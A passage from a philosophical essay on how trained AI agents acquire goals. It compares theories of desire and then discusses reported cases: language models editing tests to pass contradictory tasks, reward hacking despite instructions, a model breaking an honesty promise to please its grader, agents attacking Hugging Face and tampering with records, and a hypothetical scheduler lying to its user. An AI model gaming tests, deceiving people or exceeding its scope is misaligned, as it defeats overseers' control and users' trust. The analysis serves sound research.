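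An agent may also correct its errors by adopting another proxy. Suppose its training resumes with good guides that are all red and bad guides that are all blue. It may learn to follow only red partners, and its errors will stop. If this was the most likely revision, the theory implies that N₃ was about the red partner's route from the start. Buckner's answer that wrong revisions cause more errors doesn't solve this problem, because the new proxy never fails in this environment.

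The same problem arises whenever two properties always occur together in E, because no prediction error there can favour one over the other. Appealing to the agent's future resolves this ambiguity only if one property later occurs without the other. Shah and colleagues recommend more varied training, but warn that it is hard to anticipate all the relevant variety.

Agents that notice an error but can't stop making it pose a further difficulty. Bielecka and Miłkowski require only that an agent can detect its errors, whereas Buckner also requires a disposition to make them less likely in future. Suppose part of the follower's network registered that the current route was wrong, but this didn't affect its steering. If the signal affected nothing else either, the follower would meet neither standard. If the signal affected some other process that was sensitive to accuracy, the follower could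 meet Bielecka and Miłkowski's standard but not Buckner's.

Everyday cases favour the weaker requirement. A woman who keeps calling her new colleague by his predecessor's name, and winces every time, is clearly thinking of the new colleague even if she never breaks the habit. Buckner could reply that her other thoughts about him improve with experience, so she has a correctable representation of him despite the slip.

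A stubborn person poses a similar problem. Suppose a forager is certain that a kind of mushroom is edible. He falls ill whenever he eats it, but he blames the cooking oil and will never change his mind. He surely means what everyone else means by "edible", or he wouldn't be wrong about the mushroom. But if his failure to revise his belief determined what he meant, he might mean only "looks like this mushroom", and his belief would be true.

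One reply is that the definition requires error correction to function properly, and the forager's doesn't. But if evolution or past learning determines what counts as proper functioning, the theory depends on history again. This reply doesn't apply to the follower anyway, because its network works just as training left it. Another reply is that language may add a further tier of content, so that the forager's word gets its meaning partly from other speakers.

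A better reply is that the forager corrects his use of "edible" elsewhere. When sour milk makes him ill, he stops drinking it. His concept can therefore track what is safe to eat, even though one belief that uses it can't be corrected. Similarly, if penalties corrected N₃ in other situations, it might be about the rewarded order despite the agent's blind trust in partners. The agent that learned to find the order by trial in DeepMind's small world might pass this test. The follower can't find the order alone, so we know of no situation in which its penalties correct N₃.

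### From tracking facts to pursuing goals

N₃ was supposed to represent a fact, which sphere comes next. A goal has the opposite direction of fit, so an agent normally responds to a mismatch by acting. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, give an example that involves both acting and revising a representation. You wake at night and see what looks like a sinister figure in the corner, so you turn on the light and find a pile of clothes on a chair. According to predictive processing, a theory on which the brain works to reduce its prediction errors, you turn on the light because your brain predicts the sensations of doing so and keeps that prediction until your movements make it true. Once the light is on, the brain reduces the remaining error by giving up the hypothesis that there was a figure.

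The forward-looking definition therefore has to be changed before it can apply to goals. The prediction that you were turning on the light didn't match your sensations at first, but you didn't need to revise it.

Applying the definition to goals anyway would make an agent's goal whatever further learning would lead it to pursue, even though an agent that can learn to pursue something may not pursue it yet. The agent in Tree Gridworld would then have had the goal of chopping sustainably while it felled the last trees, and no agent that would eventually learn better could have a misgeneralised goal in the meantime.

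The idea of looking at which mismatches an agent corrects still carries over. If a goal guides an agent's actions, the agent should adjust them to achieve that goal. The follower adjusts its movements to go where its partner goes and to get round obstacles. These corrections keep it close to its partner or to the partner's route, and none that researchers have observed reduces its penalties. This is some evidence that its goal is to follow rather than to visit the spheres in order. But a Watt governor also makes constant corrections, and Bielecka and Miłkowski deny that it represents anything, so the follower's corrections alone don't show that it represents what it pursues.

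## What makes a desire or goal about one thing rather than another

Even if we knew what every state in the follower's network represented, we might not know what the agent was trying to achieve. An agent that knew sphere 3 came next would go to sphere 3 if it wanted points, and to any other sphere if it wanted to lose them. Theories of content mostly concern states that are true or false, but goals are satisfied or unsatisfied, so a theory of goals has to explain which outcome would satisfy a given goal.

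In reinforcement learning, a state representation usually describes the agent's situation, and a separate reward function scores it. But we can't infer an agent's goal from the reward function alone. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) point out in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that nothing guarantees that a learner's preferences match those implied by the reward signal.

The disjunction problem also arises for desires, but with effects in place of causes. David Papineau draws this parallel in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of his *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993). If a desire were for whatever it led to, it could never be frustrated, because its object would include every unintended consequence. A theory of desire therefore has to distinguish the result a desire is for from its other results.

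### An agent that fetches red coins

An imaginary agent makes it easier to compare the main answers. Researchers train it in rooms full of objects and give it a point for each red key it picks up. In training, every key is red and nothing else is. The agent becomes very good at this, and the researchers freeze its weights. They then put it in rooms with red coins and blue keys. It picks up the coins, leaves the keys and scores nothing.

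Suppose the agent has a perceptual state, B, that becomes active when it sees a red object, and a motivating state, D, that makes it fetch the object. D might be a desire for red keys, in which case the agent is making a mistake, or a desire for red objects, in which case it is getting what it wants.

### What the desire moves the agent to do

The most widely held theory ties desire to action. In the simplest version, to desire p is to be disposed to act in ways that bring about p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the standard objection that a woman who tends to stutter would then desire to stutter. In a more careful version, to desire p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring about p.

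An agent may do what it believes will bring about an outcome without wanting that outcome. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way, though he doesn't want to double-fault. Similarly, a network's prediction of an outcome might happen to trigger the movement that causes it, without that outcome being the network's goal.

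A more serious problem for the red-key agent is that its desire depends on its beliefs, which are just as uncertain:

| What B means | What D is for | Fetching the coin |
|---|---|---|
| "There is a red key ahead" | Having a red key | A mistake |
| "There is a red object ahead" | Having a red object | A success |

In both rows, the agent does what it believes will get it what it wants. Papineau explains why the theory can't choose between them. Write T(b) for the condition that makes a belief b true, and S(d) for the result that satisfies a desire d. The two should fit together as follows:

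If b and d cause an action, and T(b) holds, then the action brings about S(d).

We could use this principle to define truth in terms of satisfaction, or satisfaction in terms of truth. But Papineau writes that using it to define both is like trying to solve one equation with two unknowns. "There is an F ahead" and "having an F" fit the principle whatever F is, as long as F is the same in both.

The follower's desire also depends on what its internal state represents. If its state N₃ means that sphere 3 is next in the rewarded order, the desire can be to visit the spheres in that order. If N₃ means that sphere 3 is next on the partner's route, the desire can be to keep to that route. Someone who accepts the dispositional theory therefore needs a separate theory of what N₃ represents before they can say what the follower wants.

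### The result that explains why a state was kept

Papineau first explains what desires are about, then uses that to explain what beliefs are about. On his theory, a desire is for a result if some process of selection favoured that desire, or the ability to form it, because it produced that result. A belief is true in the conditions under which the actions it prompts would satisfy the desires it works with. Ruth Millikan also explains desires by their purpose. Papineau's theory can apply to a trained agent because it counts learning as selection. It also deals with the tennis player, since producing double faults isn't the purpose of his belief.

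If training kept D because it led to red keys, D is a desire for red keys. B then means that there is a red key ahead, and the agent is wrong about the coin. But this depends on whether the program that awarded the points checked the object's shape, its colour or both. Every object that passed one check in training would have passed the others, so all three programs would have awarded the same points and produced the same network.

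A selected-effects theorist can still distinguish them. If a doorman admits only members of a club, and all the members happen to wear red that evening, he admits them because they are members, not because they wear red. Likewise, D would be for keys if the program checked only shape, and for red objects if it checked only colour. So two identical networks with identical experiences could have different goals because of a line of code that made no difference to either of them.

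This reading awkwardly rules out goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal from correct rewards. If an agent's goal is whatever its designers rewarded, correct feedback always gives it the intended goal, so the follower would want to visit the spheres in the right order.

Papineau's account of human desires suggests a way to avoid this conclusion. Natural selection favours reproduction, but it gave people desires for more immediate things, such as warmth and sex, because our ancestors could seldom work out what would lead to more offspring. These desires can persist even when satisfying them brings no evolutionary benefit. For example, people go on eating chocolate after learning that it only makes them fat. The follower can't work out the order of the spheres without help, so training may have given it a desire to follow its partner instead. It would then desire the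 proxy, even though following persisted only because it led to correct visits.

Defending this answer requires the theory to explain why a desire is for one of its useful effects and not the others. Papineau's example in *Is Representation Rife?* is the desire for sex, which can lead to sex, conception and children. All three helped to preserve the desire, but a person may want only sex. Papineau borrows a test from Karen Neander, which is to find what sort of failure would show that the thing itself was malfunctioning. Lungs help supply the muscles with oxygen, but if the supply fails because the heart has stopped, there may be nothing wrong with the lungs.

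Suppose the red-key agent picks up a red key, but the scoring program has crashed and awards no point. Nothing is wrong with D, so D isn't a desire for points. When the agent picks up a coin, D again seems to be working as it did in training. If the network can tell coins from keys but confused them this time, its perception has failed. If it never learned to tell them apart, no part of it has broken down. The test therefore seems to favour a desire for red objects, and in the follower's case a desire to go where the partner goes. This extends Neander's test, though, and assumes we can separate the motivating part of a network from the perceptual part.

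Papineau's claim that desires have definite objects is also limited to creatures in which desires set goals and beliefs supply information about how to reach them. He argues that in simpler creatures, what a state represents depends on which larger system one considers it part of. If the follower is that simple, the state that drives it might represent staying near the partner when considered as part of the steering system, and making correct visits when considered as part of the system that earned points. There would then be no single answer to what it wants.

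### What the agent treats as a reward

Some philosophers think desire is fundamentally connected with learning rather than action. Fred Dretske held that an animal's desires determine which results will reinforce its behaviour. Timothy Schroeder developed this into a full theory, on which to desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning. *Three Faces of Desire*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that Schroeder mainly uses "reward" as experimental psychologists do, to mean a cause of reinforcement rather than something pleasant or deserved.

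In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan defends the theory with an experiment on people addicted to heroin. They pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine they had rated worthless, but wouldn't do so for salt water. This suggests that something can be a reward without giving pleasure. But the people were also strongly disposed to act, so the experiment doesn't show that learning is more basic to desire than action. Tan supports that claim partly with Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that delight in sunshine but can't move.

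Tan concludes that some reinforcement-learning systems can have desires. The systems he has in mind have an actor and a critic, as the CoinRun agents did. A common learning signal in such systems is the temporal-difference error,

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward that has just arrived, V(s) is the critic's prediction of future reward before the latest step, V(s′) is its prediction afterwards, and γ discounts later rewards. A positive δ makes the latest action more likely in future, and a negative δ makes it less likely.

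Suppose the red-key agent has a critic and is still learning. Let γ be 1, and suppose the critic predicts 0.5 before the agent sees an object, 0.9 when it sees a red one and 0 after it picks the object up.

| Event | Red key | Red coin |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the object | 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 | 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| Agent picks it up | 1 + 0 − 0.9 = +0.1 | 0 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 |

The agent predicts that the coin will be rewarding but doesn't treat it as a reward after getting it. Whether it desires the coin depends on the version of the reward theory of desire. Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder identify desiring something with treating it as a reward when one gets it, so on their version the agent doesn't desire the coin. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, identifies desiring something with predicting that it will be rewarding. On that version the agent does desire the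 coin, which fits with its behavior, since it goes to fetch the coin.

However, neither version can assume that the agent desires keys. The scoring program, which is separate from the network, determines when r is 1, and r drives the learning whether or not the network represents a key. An animal's brain, by contrast, has to recognise food before food can reinforce anything. A strict reader of Schroeder's definition could therefore say that the agent treats points as rewards and has no desire for keys.

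The theory is harder to apply once learning stops. After their weights are frozen, neither the red-key agent nor the follower changes its policy in response to a learning signal. If desire requires learning of that kind, both agents lost their desires when training ended, although they behave exactly as they did just before it ended. But if a drug stopped a person from learning from rewards for an hour, she could presumably still want a glass of water during that hour.

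One could reply that the drug only blocks her disposition to learn, and that freezing the weights does the same. But engineers often run a trained network without its learning algorithm, which leaves no disposition to unblock. Pober's version might survive if the frozen network still predicted reward. But engineers can also delete the critic, the part that predicts reward. If the critic is separate from the actor, the agent will move just as before, and the theory would make desire depend on a part that no longer affects what the agent does.

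Learning within an episode complicates this. For the agent that learned to explore in DeepMind's small world, points changed later choices through memory alone. If that counts as reward-based learning, even a frozen version of it could desire correct visits. The follower's penalties don't seem to affect its route, so by this standard it doesn't desire correct visits.

Papineau objects that we often satisfy a desire without reinforcing what we did to satisfy it. He has often gone to the corner shop for chocolate without coming to want trips to the shop for their own sake. He sees reinforcement as a primitive alternative to knowing how to get what one wants, because it gives an animal a new desire for the means. His objection is a good reason to doubt the theory as an account of human desire, but reinforcement could be how a trained agent comes to want to follow its partner.

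### Goals that belong to a whole agent

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, also bases goals on learning, but his account lets them persist after training ends. He begins with a problem for Dretske. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by responding to its inputs with internal states that correlate with what the pictures show. This meets Dretske's conditions for agency, but AlexNet doesn't seem to be an agent or to pursue anything.

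According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks instrumental behaviour. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, whereas an agent that learns by reinforcement can change its own future inputs. Suppose such an agent has to open a door, which earns nothing, before it can take a key, which earns a point. At first it learns only that taking the key is valuable. The next time it opens the door, it now expects a point, so its estimate of the value of opening the door rises too. It comes to open the door because doing so lets it take the key.

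On Butlin's account, something is an agent if and only if:

1. it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs, through a process that includes learning; and
2. this process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and has the function of promoting a specific form of feedback over whole episodes.

All and only such agents have goals in his sense. The goals belong to the whole system because the whole system produces sequences of actions. Its parts, such as a heart, may have functions without having goals.

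Butlin considers systems that engineers have frozen so that they no longer learn. He prefers to judge agency by how a system's outputs came about, rather than by whether it can still learn. A frozen system still acts as it does because it learned which actions led to reward, so it is still an agent. If engineers trained a second network to copy the first one's actions by showing it the correct action in each situation, the copy might behave identically, but it would not be an agent, because its own training would not have been sensitive to what its actions led to.

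On this account, the follower therefore has a goal, and a perfect copy made in this way does not. But the only goal Butlin identifies is greater reward. If a second agent learned by the same method to fetch blue boats, both agents would have that same goal, although one looks for red things and the other for blue ones. The account explains why each agent has a goal but doesn't distinguish what they pursue.

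One could make the goal more specific by adding what earned reward in training. The red-key agent's goal would then be red keys, or whatever the scoring program checked, which brings back the problem of the three programs. If the researchers changed the program to award points for red coins, fetching coins would bring the agent more reward but no red keys. Butlin doesn't say whether the agent would achieve its goal by getting more reward or by getting red keys.

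Butlin warns that his account covers only one way an action can have a goal. It isn't meant to describe a person who has a goal in mind, or the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals, so the follower could act purely from habit and still have a goal in his sense. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) later argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do what could reasonably be called acting for reasons. Such an agent would have to compare the outcomes it predicted, and those comparisons could show a preference for keys over coins, but nobody has shown that the follower searches ahead.

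### Target states and success metrics

Some of these disagreements arise because people use "goal" for both target states and success metrics. A target state is a situation the agent acts to bring about. A success metric is a quantity used to score results during learning. The success metric was points for both the red-key agent and the follower, but the red-key agent's target state may be having a red object, and the follower's may be staying with its partner.

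Butlin can therefore be right that the follower's goal is greater reward, since he is describing what its learning promoted. Shah and colleagues can also be right that its goal is to follow its partner, since they are describing where its actions lead. It is clearest that these two notions of a goal differ in a frozen agent, which still has its target states but no longer learns from the metric.

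The follower shows no sign of following its partner as a means to reward, since it keeps following when doing so loses it points. In slides about the nature of reward, de Font Reaulx discusses a familiar objection to a similar view of people, on which everything we do is a way to get a reward signal. If that were so, the best life would consist of pressing a button that produced the signal. Yet we regard such behaviour as a disorder, and we can resist it when we think about it. He contrasts this view with one on which reward is the satisfaction of goals we have acquired, such as seeing our children flourish.

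The distinction doesn't settle every dispute, because the four accounts can still disagree about the target state:

| Account | Goal of the agent that fetches coins | Goal of the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | Red keys or red objects, depending on its beliefs | Correct visits or the partner's route, depending on its beliefs |
| Selected effects | What the scoring program checked, or red objects by Neander's test | Correct visits, or following by Neander's test |
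| Reward-based | None after freezing, or red objects if it still predicts reward from them | None after freezing, or whatever it still predicts will bring reward |
| Butlin | Greater reward | Greater reward |

Fetching coins is a failure on both Butlin's account and the plain version of the selected-effects account. With Neander's test, the selected-effects account may instead imply that the agent is succeeding, as a dispositional theorist who takes B to mean "red object" would say. The reward-based account is the only one on which a goal can disappear when the weights freeze. The follower's persistence is not enough to settle its goal on any of these accounts.

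### Explaining an agent and predicting it

A main reason to ask about an agent's goal is to predict what it will do next, and historical accounts can seem useless for this. Someone who knew only that the red-key agent's goal was to get red keys would expect it to ignore the coins. The three scoring programs could also produce identical networks that would behave the same way in any room, yet a historical account may give those networks three different goals. These differences can't help anyone predict what the networks will do.

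Goals predict behaviour only in combination with beliefs. An agent that wants red keys will fetch a red coin if it believes that the coin is a red key. But to predict this, we have to know that the agent mistakes any red object for a red key. Once we know that, we don't need to decide whether its goal is red keys or red objects to make the prediction.

A better reply is that we need different notions of a goal to predict behaviour and to explain it. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. On a dark beach this usually leads them to the sea, but street lamps can draw them inland. To predict where the hatchlings will go, a warden needs to know that they head for light. To explain why they do so, she also needs to know that light used to lead their ancestors to the water.

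Papineau draws a related distinction between explaining what people do and explaining what they achieve. If a woman wants G and believes that doing F will produce G, this explains why she does F, whether or not her belief is true. To explain why she gets G, we also need the fact that her belief is true. Similarly, we could predict the follower's path from how its inner states drive it, without knowing what those states are about. Their content matters when we explain why the same states reliably took it to the right spheres in training but take it to the wrong ones behind an anti-expert.

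This reply is convincing, but it limits what a historical claim about goals can establish. When engineers warn that an agent has the wrong goal, they usually mean that it will pursue the wrong things. Saying that the follower's goal is to make correct visits, because training rewarded those, gives no assurance about its behaviour. In particular, it gives us no reason to expect that the agent would leave its partner if it learned the correct order. For that, we would need evidence about the agent's present dispositions, from tests or from the network's internals.

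An agent's training history can still help predict its behavior, even for someone who thinks that history plays no part in determining its goal. An engineer who knows that all the keys in training were red, and that nothing else was, can see that the agent's success there didn't show whether it would pursue keys or red objects, and can test it with a red coin and a blue key.

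## Agents that pursue a proxy they can say is wrong

An agent that pursues a bad proxy may be mistaken about the proxy. That explanation is less plausible when a system correctly states what people want and then does something else. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduler that learned to organise Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she asks it to set up a video call. The scheduler knows that she prefers this, but it tries to tempt her to a restaurant by mentioning the curry there. When she says she would rather not get sick, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease, and she gives in.

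The follower's persistence does little to show that the proxy is its goal, because the follower may not have taken in the evidence and had no better method available. Neither explanation fits the scheduler, which knows what Alice wants and could arrange a video call at least as easily as a dinner. It also changes tactics when she resists, which a habit of booking tables wouldn't explain. So it seems to want her meetings to take place in restaurants.

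One could still say that the scheduler wants what is best for Alice and wrongly believes she would be happier eating out, since people sometimes lie to friends for their friends' own good. Shah and colleagues rule this out by supposing that the scheduler may know she would not prefer the resulting health outcomes. But they can do so only because they invented the scheduler. With a real system, we need evidence of what it knows and whether that knowledge affects what it does. A language model can at least answer questions about what its user wanted, whereas the follower can't be asked about its partner.

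### Four descriptions of the conflict

The simplest description is that the system knowingly pursues a proxy. It treats people's wishes as facts about its environment, which it uses or works around to pursue the proxy.

Another possibility is that the agent has several goals, and the context determines which one it pursues. In conversation, a language model might try to do what people ask, but when writing code it might try to get tests to pass. It would then have the intended goal, though not in every situation.

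Weakness of will is a third possibility. Someone who decides she has had enough to drink may order another glass anyway. She knows what she should do and in some sense wants to do it, but she acts on another desire. This description fits a system only if it has reached its own judgment about what it should do, and knowing that somebody else would object is not enough.

Finally, the system's verbal knowledge may never affect how it selects actions. Aristotle thought people overcome by passion could say the right words without the knowledge that should go with them, like drunkards reciting the verses of Empedocles. A language model might likewise produce "the user wouldn't want this" through a process that doesn't influence what it does next.

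These descriptions suggest different responses to three things an experimenter could do:

| Description | Told of the mismatch | Asked to reconsider | Given an easy honest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing pursuit of a proxy | Little change, since it already knows | Defends or hides what it did | Ignores it unless it serves the proxy |
| Goals that vary with context | Changes if the wording brings another goal into play | Changes for now, but not on the next similar task | Takes it if the offer changes which goal is in control |
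| Weakness of will | Agrees, and improves a little | Often corrects itself, then lapses under pressure | Usually takes it |
| Verbal knowledge cut off from action | Agrees, and carries on | Explains the mistake and repeats it | Ignores it unless training has tied the offer to an action |

Much depends on the proxy. A system that knowingly pursues approval will change its conduct at once when told that people disapprove of that conduct, because it has learned something about how to get approval. It would then be hard to distinguish from a system that cares what people want.

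### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave language models programming tasks whose automated tests contradicted the written task, so a model could pass only by violating the task. In some, the researchers changed one expected answer, so that a test required 3 where the task implied 2. In others, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They instructed the models to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if the tests were faulty.

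GPT-5, the most capable model tested, passed 76 per cent of the tasks from real software projects that had one altered answer, and 54 per cent of those whose tests contradicted each other. On self-contained programming puzzles with one altered answer, it passed only 2.9 per cent.

A pass shows that the model violated the task, but not that it knew it was doing so. Claude Opus 4.1 once justified what it did as keeping the program compatible with older versions, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. Editing the tests is better evidence that a model knew, because the instructions expressly forbade it. On the project tasks with contradictory tests, such edits accounted for more than 79 per cent of the violations by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder.

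Stricter instructions sometimes had a large effect. On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92 per cent under loose instructions to 1 per cent under the strictest, and the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. The loosest instructions were to write a program that met the specification and passed all the tests, so a model that departed from the specification may have guessed wrongly which mattered more. The false-belief reading remains plausible to that extent. But misunderstanding is a poor explanation of the results on the project tasks, where GPT-5 still passed 54 per cent under strict instructions, compared with 66 per cent under looser ones.

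Zhong and colleagues also let a model that found an error in the task end the run by submitting a fixed phrase asking for human help. On the project tasks with contradictory tests, this option reduced GPT-5's pass rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12. If these models had been set on passing the tests, they should have ignored the option, because taking it meant giving up the pass. The drop fits better with weakness of will or with goals that vary with context. But the option also reminded the models that the task might contain errors, and taking it spared them further reports of failure, so we can't tell which of these caused the drop. The option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1, so the same description may not fit every model.

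If weakness of will were the explanation, repeated failure should also make a model perform worse. Allowing several attempts, with a report after each, raised the average pass rate on these tasks, but only from 33 to 38 per cent.

Other results suggest that telling a model not to cheat may achieve very little. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints figures from a June 2025 report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. "Reward hacking" here means scoring well by a method the designers didn't intend.

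| Added to the prompt | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The table doesn't give the number of runs, so the differences of 10 or 15 points may mean little. But none of the requests came close to stopping the behaviour. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* found that o3 cheated the most of five models across four scenarios, and often cheated even when told not to.

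The strictest instructions in ImpossibleBench told the model to stop and explain the fault instead of cheating, while METR's prompts mostly listed what to avoid. That may be why the ImpossibleBench instructions worked better, though the two studies used different tasks. Plausibly, knowing that an action is unwanted has little effect on a model until it also has an alternative. In both studies the instructions came with the task, so neither shows what happens if someone interrupts a model that is already cheating and asks it to reconsider.

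### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that violates a task to pass its tests might care about the tests themselves, finishing, or the verdict of whatever scores it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish some of these motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

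The researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor. If the prompt had simply stated the grader's preferences, the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

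The models were snapshots of o3 from different stages of a training run aimed at improving its capabilities, before any safety training. The rates at which they broke the promise were:

| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later snapshot usually did what it believed the grader rewarded, whichever way round the preferences were. It would have broken the promise in both conditions if it had only wanted to finish the task, and the two figures would have been reversed if it had wanted to do what the company's leadership preferred. A habit of finishing tasks would also not have responded to the documents this way.

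The experiment also counts against the idea that what a model has learned from text never affects its actions. Training on documents changed what the model did, and its written reasoning often made the choice explicit. If the documents changed its habits directly rather than its beliefs, documents about other people's preferences should have had similar effects. Højmark and colleagues tested this on 14 sets of coding tasks, using matters of programming style. As training went on, the snapshots increasingly sided with the grader against other authorities, while their choices between two non-grader authorities changed comparatively little.

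Weakness of will is not a natural description of the broken promise. A weak-willed agent might keep its word more often when it gives up less by doing so, but the later snapshot seems to have had settled priorities. We could test for weakness by offering to let a model bind itself in advance, for example by giving up access to the tests before it starts a programming task. A model that wants to follow the specification but expects to be tempted has reason to accept, while one that only wants to pass the tests has reason to refuse.

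Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't show why a model seeks reward. It might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. They also treat reward-seeking as a property a model has in some range of situations, because the same model may reason about graders when writing code and follow other rules of thumb in ordinary chat. That leaves open whether the late snapshot has one goal that doesn't affect its behavior in ordinary chat, or several that guide its behavior in different situations.

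### Agents that knew an attack was out of scope

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents wrote as they worked. Many had tasks that, by accident, could not be completed using the only method the instructions allowed.

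The investigators concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They used another AI system to label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. The system labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in finding solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. When asked for one main motive, it chose understanding or gaining access to the scorer for about 60 per cent of agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

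In a smaller check of between 10 and 30 records, agents often stated that the behaviour was unintended. None concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and "peers" were taking part. This agent mentioned a reason against the attack but decided that other considerations outweighed it. It didn't conclude that it should stop, so this isn't a case of weakness of will.

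These agents' ethical judgements did occasionally influence their actions, although METR found that this was rare. One agent refused to join in. Another held back from an action that might have damaged the company's systems, but kept using the access it had obtained. A third asked the group whether it should email a dataset's owner, and dropped the idea when another agent objected.

The agents falsely believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents had already found answers that would have earned full marks. This mistake explains why they spent days investigating the scorer instead of submitting an answer. But they were mistaken only about how to get a pass, not about what their instructions allowed. An agent can therefore be wrong about how to achieve a proxy and still be right that the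 proxy isn't what people want.

Wanting to pass its own task doesn't explain everything an agent did. Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. Several of these believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they had little to lose. But at least one had a large share of its working budget left and hesitated before agreeing. These agents seem to have had a mixture of aims, including helping the group, rather than only pursuing a score.

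The incident is less informative about honest alternatives. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that did. Some agents saw no way to report the problem, but they didn't look for one. Nobody had offered the agents the kind of exit that worked on GPT-5 in ImpossibleBench, so we can't say whether they would have taken it.

### Did training reward the proxy?

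If training rewarded the proxy, the feedback was faulty and the case is specification gaming, not goal misgeneralisation. We often don't know whether it did. Zhong and colleagues, for example, tested finished models without examining how their developers had trained them. Suppose training scored a model's programs by running tests. If the tests were always sound, the feedback during training was correct, and a model that later violates the task to pass a bad test has misgeneralised. But if the model earned reward in training by fooling some of the tests, training taught it to do so, and the case is specification gaming.

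According to Rogero, successful cheating reinforces cheating, and the developers of the Qwen models found some evidence of this in their own training. He also reports that OpenAI kept training its models for over two months while they were exploiting one of its internal systems, and infers that this reinforced the behaviour. METR's investigation didn't cover how training had produced the attack on Hugging Face, but one researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of their loyalty to the group.

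Under a simple history-based theory, the follower has the intended goal, because following its partner was only a means to earning points. By the same reasoning, a model that writes programs has the proxy as its goal when tests determine its reward, because passing the tests earns the reward and writing a correct program is the means to passing. Under this theory, a model that tricks a test is not mistaken about its goal.

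That standard can give awkward results, as the scheduler shows. Suppose training rewarded it for arranging Alice's meetings where she preferred, and during training she always preferred restaurants. By that standard, its goal would be to put her meetings where she prefers, even when it lies to her to keep them from being held there.

Training also has a particular difficulty in removing a goal of pleasing the grader. One bad partner in training is enough to make following costly. For a given task, let g(a) be the score that the grader gives to action a. Let a* be the action with the highest score, and let a′ be the action the designers want. Then

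g(a*) ≥ g(a′)

on every task, whether or not the grader is accurate. A model that correctly predicts the grader's verdict can always choose a*, so no further example will earn it less reward than a model that does what the designers want. Training may still favour the second model if it is easier to learn, or if the first sometimes mispredicts the grader. But adding more varied tasks is not a reliable cure, as Højmark and colleagues warn.

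More training may also remove the behaviour from some situations and leave it in others. Rogero describes work at Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat became more prone to deception and sabotage. Training on human feedback removed these tendencies from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Someone who only chatted with such a model would form a favourable impression of its goals that was accurate only for chats.

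### What a model's words are evidence of

When a model says its user would not want a certain action, that is good evidence that the model has information about the user's wishes. It doesn't show that this information affects the model's actions, or that the model wants what the user wants.

Suppose researchers freeze the follower's network and train a separate output to indicate, from the state of the follower's memory, whether the partner is leading it to the wrong spheres. If the output is accurate, the memory contains that information. But the follower still moves as it did before, because nothing connects the new output to its steering. We could now say that the follower "admits" its partner is wrong, but that would not explain why it follows.

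Language models differ from this follower because what they write becomes part of the input for their next step, so a sentence in a model's reasoning can affect its action, though we can't assume that it does. The timing of the sentence also matters, because a model that cheats and then correctly says its user would have objected may have worked this out only when asked. Someone else reading the record could give the same answer.

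Concealment is stronger evidence that such knowledge guides action. Shah and colleagues observe that a model would have no reason to deceive people about its conduct unless it knew that the conduct wasn't what they intended. METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents whose records it examined were clearly interested in tampering with those records. These agents said they aimed to deceive the scorer, and only rarely and weakly expressed a wish to hide from people. So they were guided by knowing that the scorer would reject their method, which is different from knowing that their developers would object, though they may also have known that.

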